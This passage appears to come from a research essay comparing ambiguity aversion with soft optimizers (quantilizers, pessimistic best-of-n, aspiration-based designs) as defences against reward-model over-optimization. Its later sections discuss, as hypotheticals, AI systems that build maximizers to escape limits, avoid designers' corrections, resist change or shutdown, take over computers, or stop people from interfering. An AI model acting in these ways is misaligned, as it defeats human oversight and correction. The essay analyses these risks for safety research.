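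On the language task, the proxy had 70 million parameters and the model that supplied the true reward had 8 billion. An ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the base policy on this task, and its worst-case result was lower than that of worst-case training.

### Pessimistic selection

Designers can also be cautious when they select answers, without retraining the language model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that randomly accepts or rejects sampled answers in a way that imposes a chi-squared penalty. On GSM8K, as the number of samples grew, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n sampling rose and then fell, but the accuracy of this method did not fall.

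They also prove a limit on what any selection method can achieve. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on ordinary answers, and let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of some better policy from the original language model. In the worst case, every method falls short of that policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

If rewards run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1 and C is 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25. Although caution can stop extra samples from doing harm, it cannot make up for a reward model that is unreliable about unusual answers.

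In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this method too conservative because it penalizes unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they lower the answer's score. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

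The test used a language model with 3 billion parameters. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

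The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems, yet the penalty helped on all three tests. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best.

These gains are not evidence for ambiguity aversion over expected utility. A Bayesian who expected the reward model to make larger errors on unusual answers would also lower those answers' scores, as in the earlier example of two actions with different error variances. The experiment shows that knowing where a proxy is unreliable helps, and either kind of agent can use that knowledge.

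Among the selection methods here, the combined rule of Yu and colleagues has the strongest published result on GSM8K, where it beats the reward model alone by 9.6 percentage points at 512 samples. In reinforcement learning simulations by Liu and colleagues, worst-case training was the most robust method but had no clear lead on true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a method that uses calibrated uncertainty estimates to reweight rewards during training. It reduced over-optimization compared with a standard method on three preference datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing such estimates. These methods were tested on different models and tasks, so the results do not show which is best overall.

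## Which defences of ambiguity aversion also defend soft optimizers

In the experiments, the best rule depended on what kind of errors the proxy made. Designers of a new system usually don't know this in advance, so they need a reason not to fully maximize that holds without this knowledge. Defenders of ambiguity aversion have offered several such reasons for choosing f1 and f4. Since quantilizing is a form of worst-case choice, the same reasons might support it too.

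### Thin evidence

One defence says that an agent should not act on a probability its evidence doesn't support. This defence is weak for the urn, where an even split between red and yellow is the obvious estimate. It is stronger for an AI's objective, because designers have no similar symmetry to rely on when they estimate how far a reward model overrates a plan that nobody has tried.

An agent that plans for the worst case needs some limit on how bad things can be. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. Someone has to know that few of the apples are rotten, but not which ones. For a quantilizer, that means knowing how much hidden harm people's actions do on average.

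Carey sets out when this is realistic in *When to use quantilization*. The basic assumption is that people who forget to mention a possible failure at least do not commit it often themselves. The task must also meet four conditions:

- Doing somewhat better than a person is good enough.
- Everything important appears either in the proxy or in the way people do the task.
- The AI does not reduce the frequency of rare, very large benefits that nobody has noticed.
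- Scores differ enough to make it worth departing from imitation.

The last condition can fail even if the proxy is fairly good. Suppose people score 0.50 on average, the top tenth of their actions score 0.52, and the average hidden cost is 0.005. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gains 0.02 in score, but its largest possible expected hidden cost rises by 0.045, from 0.005 to 0.05, so imitating people has the better guarantee. Carey leaves open whether any important task meets all four conditions.

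Tasks that people cannot yet do are the hardest case. A commenter on *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out that quantilizing may be fine for stacking blocks, but that curing cancer requires something outside the normal range of human behaviour. We then have little evidence about the whole class of useful actions, and can learn little about them from the average over human behaviour.

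Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a car had to get over a hill, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning. The third was a pinball game in which an AI could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, agents that maximized the proxy did badly on the true objective, and quantilizers did better. But quantilizers did substantially better than imitation only with the hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which Taylor's guarantee held. One likely reason is that the quantilizers had only samples of human play to learn from, and learned the top fraction imperfectly.

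Designers must also choose how strongly to optimize. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) treats the quantilizer's threshold as given and leaves open when an agent could set it from experience. Setting it by trial and error is risky because, as *Embedded Agency* warns, stronger optimization may keep improving results until it suddenly fails. Thin evidence is therefore a good reason to quantilize when designers know little about individual actions but a lot about their average. If they know little about either, thin evidence supports imitation or leaving the task alone.

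### Optimization as a manipulator

Critics of ambiguity aversion accept caution when someone can rig the odds. Nobody rigs the urn, but a powerful search for the plan that scores highest on a proxy might have much the same effect as rigging. Suppose one plan in a million has a fault that gives it the highest score. An AI that picks a plan at random has a one in a million chance of choosing it, while a maximizer always chooses it. For the designers, the result is the same as if an opponent had read the maximizer's code and put the fault in the plan it would choose.

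Al-Najjar and Weinstein think caution makes sense when another party knows more about the odds and may act against one's interests. A search meets the first condition, because its result depends on errors the designers have not found. It may also meet the second. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large enough space of options is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies. For example, a plan might include running a program with its own aims, and the designers would then face a real opponent.

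The comparison fails in one respect, because an opponent can fill the urn after hearing the bet, while a proxy's errors stay the same if the AI changes its rule. The quantilizer's derivation assumes an adversary who distributes hidden harms after seeing the policy, so it guards against more than a search can do. Because the errors are fixed, a Bayesian who knows how large they tend to be can discount the scores.

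Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complain that theories of ambiguity aversion treat the amount of caution as a matter of taste, when it should follow from what the opponent can do and wants to do. A search has no desires, and its power depends on how many options it compares and how large the errors are. If designers know both, they should use them to decide how cautious to be. If they don't know the size of the errors, they can still infer from the comparison that the errors will probably count against their choice, which someone betting on the urn cannot infer.

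Real manipulators create a worse problem, because they can spoil the base distribution. A comment on *When to use quantilization* discusses teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Suppose a school hires at random from the tenth of teachers with the best scores. If 1% of all teachers inflate their scores, they make up at most 10% of those it hires. But once teachers learn how the school chooses, 10% of them may inflate their scores, and the school could end up hiring only from that group. A reply to the comment concedes that there is then no argument that faked performance stays limited. Manipulation of this kind is a strong reason for caution, but using a quantilizer is the wrong way to be cautious about it.

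Demski describes another defence against manipulation in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*. An AI's beliefs might include hostile hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then mislead it. One remedy is for the AI to make a prediction only when its leading hypotheses closely agree. If 99 of 100 hypotheses are hostile and one is honest, the AI will not accept a false prediction from the hostile ones, though their disagreement can block a true one. This is closer to Bewley's theory than to maxmin, because Bewley's theory also requires every prior to agree.

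### Sticking to a random choice

The urn agent changes its mind when it learns something about the ball, but a soft optimizer can change its mind merely because its own coin has landed. In the earlier example, one of two plans is worth 10 and the other 0, and the AI doesn't know which. A worst-case AI prefers a coin toss between them, worth 5 on average, to a third plan worth a sure 4. If the coin selects the first plan, the AI drops it for the third, because the first could be worth 0. An AI that foresees this knows from the start that it will get only 4. A quantilizer that reassessed each action after drawing it would have the same reason to back out.

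In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Appel answers the common objection that a capable agent will rewrite itself to stop randomizing. The answer is a rule for updating the set of possible objectives. Let *h* be what has happened so far. For each objective V in the set, the agent scores a way of continuing as

(probability of *h*) × (expected value of V after *h*) + (expected contribution to V from branches where *h* did not happen)

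It then uses the lowest of these totals. Appel proves that choosing the continuation with the highest updated score does at least as well, by the agent's original standard, as choosing one to maximize anything else. This is because the updated score is the original score of the whole policy, with the agent's behaviour in other branches held fixed. So an agent that updates this way never expects to gain by switching to a different objective after seeing *h*.

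The next table applies the rule after the coin has selected the first plan. Each branch has a probability of one half.

| What the AI would have done if the coin had selected the second plan | Choice now | Total if the first plan is faulty | Total if the second plan is faulty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken the second plan | First plan | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Taken the second plan | Third plan | 7 | 2 | 2 |
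| Taken the third plan | First plan | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Taken the third plan | Third plan | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An AI that would have taken the second plan now carries out the first and gets its guaranteed average of 5. But an AI that would have taken the third plan also takes it now. The two AIs know the same things about the plans and have seen the same toss, yet they choose differently because of what they would have done in a branch that did not happen. The prize on yellow had a similar effect on the urn agent that kept to its plan.

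Appel's rule still has an advantage over Hanany and Klibanoff's, under which the agent needs to know its choice before it can update. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton avoided this circularity in 1993 by letting updated beliefs depend only on what the plan prescribes outside the event. Appel's rule does this too. It also keeps every objective in the set, so the agent does not have to act as if it has learned something about them. But the agent has to work out what it would do in branches it will never reach, which may take a great deal of computation.

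Whether other branches deserve this influence depends on how people use the AI. If a company runs 1,000 copies, each flipping its own coin, about half actually take each plan, and the average result is close to 5. But if one AI makes a single irreversible decision, only one branch happens, so a good result in the other would help nobody.

### Repeated choices

A quantilizer's guarantee weakens when it chooses repeatedly. With *q* at 0.1, quantilizing three independent steps separately can make a sequence of three actions 1,000 times as likely as it is when people choose. Suppose people make a certain risky move 1% of the time at each step, and disaster follows only if they make it at all three. The probability of disaster is one in a million when people choose and up to one in a thousand when the quantilizer does.

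The AI can limit this by using a higher *q* at each step or by quantilizing once over whole plans. The table assumes that scores at each step are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Method over three steps | Largest increase in a sequence's probability | Average score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 0.50 |
| Each step separately, *q* = 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Each step separately, *q* = 0.464 | 10 | 0.77 |
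| Whole plan at once, *q* = 0.1 | 10 | 0.79 |

If the increase is limited to a factor of 10 over 100 steps, the AI averages about 0.51 when it quantilizes each step and 0.55 when it quantilizes whole plans. Either way, the AI hardly does better than people. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The compounding matters only if harms depend on combinations of actions. If each risky action causes separate harm and these harms add up, the total expected harm is at most ten times the human total, however many steps there are. Designers therefore need to estimate, from thin evidence, how harms combine as well as how large they are on average.

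### Soft optimizers that build maximizers

A quantilizer might also escape its limits by building a maximizer. Demski notes in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* that building a superintelligent AI is far from the laziest way to solve a problem today, but a world with highly intelligent quantilizers would already contain the tools to build one. A quantilizer could then make a maximizer by "turning up its own knob". *Embedded Agency* adds more generally that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

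A maximizer has such a reason to preserve its objective. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car it builds and 1 for each electric car. The agent can create a successor that values electric cars differently, and it avoids doing so only when the change could lead to behaviour its own objective ranks lower. If the new value is still below 2, the successor would go on building petrol cars, so the agent is indifferent. If the new value is 2, the successor might build electric cars, so the agent avoids creating it.

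A quantilizer ranks possible successors by the same proxy it uses for everything else. Even if people build quantilizers and maximizers equally often, the maximizer ranks higher because it will achieve a higher proxy score. The only protection is that building a maximizer is rare in the base distribution. If people hand a task to a maximizer once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 does so at most 1% of the time. If people do so 5% of the time, the quantilizer may do so half the time. The protection therefore weakens as people delegate more work to powerful AI systems.

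A commenter on Appel's post replies that an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if the limit on average error is correct. If building a maximizer leads to terrible results, people must do it rarely, since otherwise the average error would exceed the limit. This is true, but the limit then has to cover everything the AI's successors might do. The commenter also doubts that Appel's theorem addresses the danger of an AI building a maximizer, since it shows that an agent will keep its objective after new observations, not that it will avoid building a different kind of agent.

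A worst-case AI could avoid the danger by applying its caution to everything that happens, including what its successors do. It would then treat the maximizer's plans as unfamiliar and possibly terrible, and would not build the maximizer.

### Learning what people want

People can correct a bad proxy only if the AI uses what they tell it. An agent that pays to avoid an announcement about the urn might also avoid hearing about its own objective. Choosing by the worst case does not by itself make an agent avoid information. If the AI in the two-plan example can ask its designers which plan is faulty, and their answer is certain to be right, it gets 10 in either case instead of an average of 5, so it would give up as much as 5 to ask.

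A problem arises when the designers' answers can be wrong. Suppose they are right 90% of the time. Following their answer is worth 9 on average whichever plan is faulty, so the AI intends to follow it. The designers then say that the first plan is faulty. If the AI's set of priors includes every probability from 0 to 1, the second plan is certain to be faulty on one of them, and Bayes's rule cannot change a probability of 1. After the AI updates each prior separately, the second plan might still be worthless, so the AI takes the third plan for a sure 4, however many such answers it receives.

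Designers can prevent this by giving the AI a narrower set of priors. If the probability that the first plan is faulty starts between 10% and 90%, a single answer raises the range to between 50% and 99%, and the AI follows the advice. Alternatively, they can use Appel's update, which counts what the AI would have gained if it had heard the opposite answer. Following the answer then still guarantees 9, while switching to the third plan guarantees only 3.6. The AI follows the answer in this case because of the influence of other branches, which had looked like a defect.

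A maxmin AI can prefer not to hear a partial answer about its objective, even if the answer is certain to be true. Suppose there are three possible objectives, black, red and yellow, and the AI knows only that black has a probability of 1/3. A plan is worth 10 if it serves the true objective and nothing otherwise, and each available plan serves either yellow and black or yellow and red. This has the same structure as the urn problem, so a maxmin AI that foresees its change of mind would give up as much as 3.33 in value to choose a plan before its designers could tell it whether the objective was yellow. People's corrections are often partial in this way, because people may see that a system is pursuing the wrong objective before they can say what the right one is.

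The risk of a small loss can also stop an AI from learning about its environment. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) proves that a pessimistic agent may never run a test that would show which of two environments it is in. For example, suppose that each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous step's, and that a safe action earns 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. Running the test and acting on the result is worth 8.1 in the good environment. In the bad one, the agent would play safe after the test and get only 4.5, so an agent that considers only the worst case would skip the test.

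A worst-case agent refuses the test to avoid losing 0.5, while a Bayesian who thinks the good environment is 60% likely values the test at 6.66 and runs it. The paper's agent judges by a low percentile of the possible results, and with the same 60% probability it refuses the test if that percentile is the 40th or lower. Playing safe produces the same observations in both environments, so the agent never learns that it was too pessimistic.

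That proof is about environments, but the same calculation applies if the agent is unsure which of two objectives is right and loses a little by asking. It could then keep to a mediocre plan that is acceptable under both objectives and never find out that people wanted something better.

A quantilizer has a further reason not to ask people about the true objective. In Appel's description, it believes that the objective it was given is "unfixably corrupted" and that the average error is limited, and it believes nothing else about the true objective. It therefore can't learn from what people say unless its designers also tell it how those statements relate to the true objective. The commenter on Appel's post adds that an AI that applies its caution to everything that happens has an incentive to stop people from doing things that lead to unfamiliar situations. The broad caution that keeps it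 from building a maximizer might therefore also lead it to resist being changed, if it has never seen such a change before.

### The designer's choice

A designer who maximizes expected utility can have good reason to build an AI that doesn't. Suppose the proxy may have a fault that gives its highest score to a plan worth −100. People choose this plan one time in 1,000, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses it at most one time in 100.

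| AI | Value without the fault | Value with the fault | Expected value if the fault is 10% likely | Expected value if it is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 10 | −100 | −1 | 8.9 |
| Quantilizer | 8.5 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Imitator | 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The designer builds the quantilizer if the fault is 10% likely and the maximizer if it is 1% likely, switching at about 1.4%. The designer uses a single probability and is not averse to ambiguity.

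A Bayesian will ask why the designer doesn't give this probability to the AI and let it maximize expected true value. An AI that knew its top plan had a 10% chance of being worth −100 would expect −1 from it and choose another. But the designer may believe only that some plan among millions has such a fault, and not know which features would reveal it. Training may also fail to give the AI the designer's beliefs. A limit on how far the AI departs from human behaviour is much easier to specify.

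This is the best of the defences for soft optimization, but it gives almost no support to people who choose f1 and f4. A company may forbid its buyers to spend more than a fixed sum because it can't pass on all its knowledge or check every decision. It can do this without thinking that every larger purchase is irrational. Someone who bets on the urn makes the decision themselves, so no knowledge gets lost between designer and agent. If they think red and yellow are equally likely, they can act on that belief.

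The defence resembles Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account of Ellsberg's choices, in which people apply a useful habit where it doesn't fit. A designer can make the same mistake by quantilizing with a proxy that has become reliable. In the experiments with large reward models, for example, the weakest penalty gave the best results.

Some objections to ambiguity aversion also have less force from a designer's point of view. If a person pays an exploiter 0.5 for something they could have kept for free, critics take this as a sign that the person's preferences are flawed. To a designer, the 0.5 is a recurring loss, which may be acceptable if the same rule prevents a loss of 100. Whether the AI would endorse its own choices on reflection matters to the designer only if the AI can rewrite itself. Stability then becomes a practical requirement, and Appel's theorem establishes part of it.

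### Safety criteria instead of chance

The designer also has options besides maximizers, quantilizers and imitators. In 2024, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues published a series on LessWrong about aspiration-based designs, in which an AI aims to reach a set target instead of the highest possible score. There are usually many plans that would reach a modest target. Heitzig and colleagues think the AI should use explicit safety criteria to choose among them, whereas a quantilizer would choose among good plans at random.

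They object that choosing at random may take too much computation when plans have many steps, unless the AI can choose step by step, and that unsafe plans may not be rare. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies its results on power-seeking to quantilizers, among other decision rules, using a base distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely. To illustrate the idea, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others available. If we assign four different scores to these outcomes in every possible order, the highest score goes to one of those three in three quarters of the cases. In those cases, a quantilizer that chooses from the top quarter of outcomes stays on.

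A base distribution taken from human behaviour could avoid this if people rarely resist being stopped. It also prevents a trick that worries a commenter on *Explained Simply*, in which an AI generates thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan. If the base distribution treats every item on a list equally, the variations together get almost all the probability. Under a human base distribution, they share the probability people gave to plans of that kind.

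Heitzig and colleagues want criteria that measure how much power, resources and control the AI would have at each point. Suppose ten plans reach the target, and four of them involve taking over more computers. Choosing a plan at random gives a 40% chance of a takeover. A criterion that detects such takeovers rules out those four plans, because it uses the designers' knowledge of what is dangerous, which random choice does not.

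But such criteria are also proxies. One measure of power counts the situations the AI could bring about, but counting them all may be infeasible, so Heitzig and colleagues are looking for approximations. If the AI always picks the plan that scores safest, it may pick one whose danger the approximation misses. Suppose one of the six remaining plans in the example has a hidden fault that makes it look safest. An AI that picks the safest-looking plan will always choose it, while an AI that picks at random from the six will choose it one time in six.

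A modest target doesn't remove every conflict either. One critic of the series points out that an AI asked for just a few trillion paperclips might still stop people from interfering, because that makes success more certain. Heitzig and colleagues reply that the AI should refuse a task like this because it conflicts with what other people want, and that people may have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. They present their designs as only one possible part of a safety solution.
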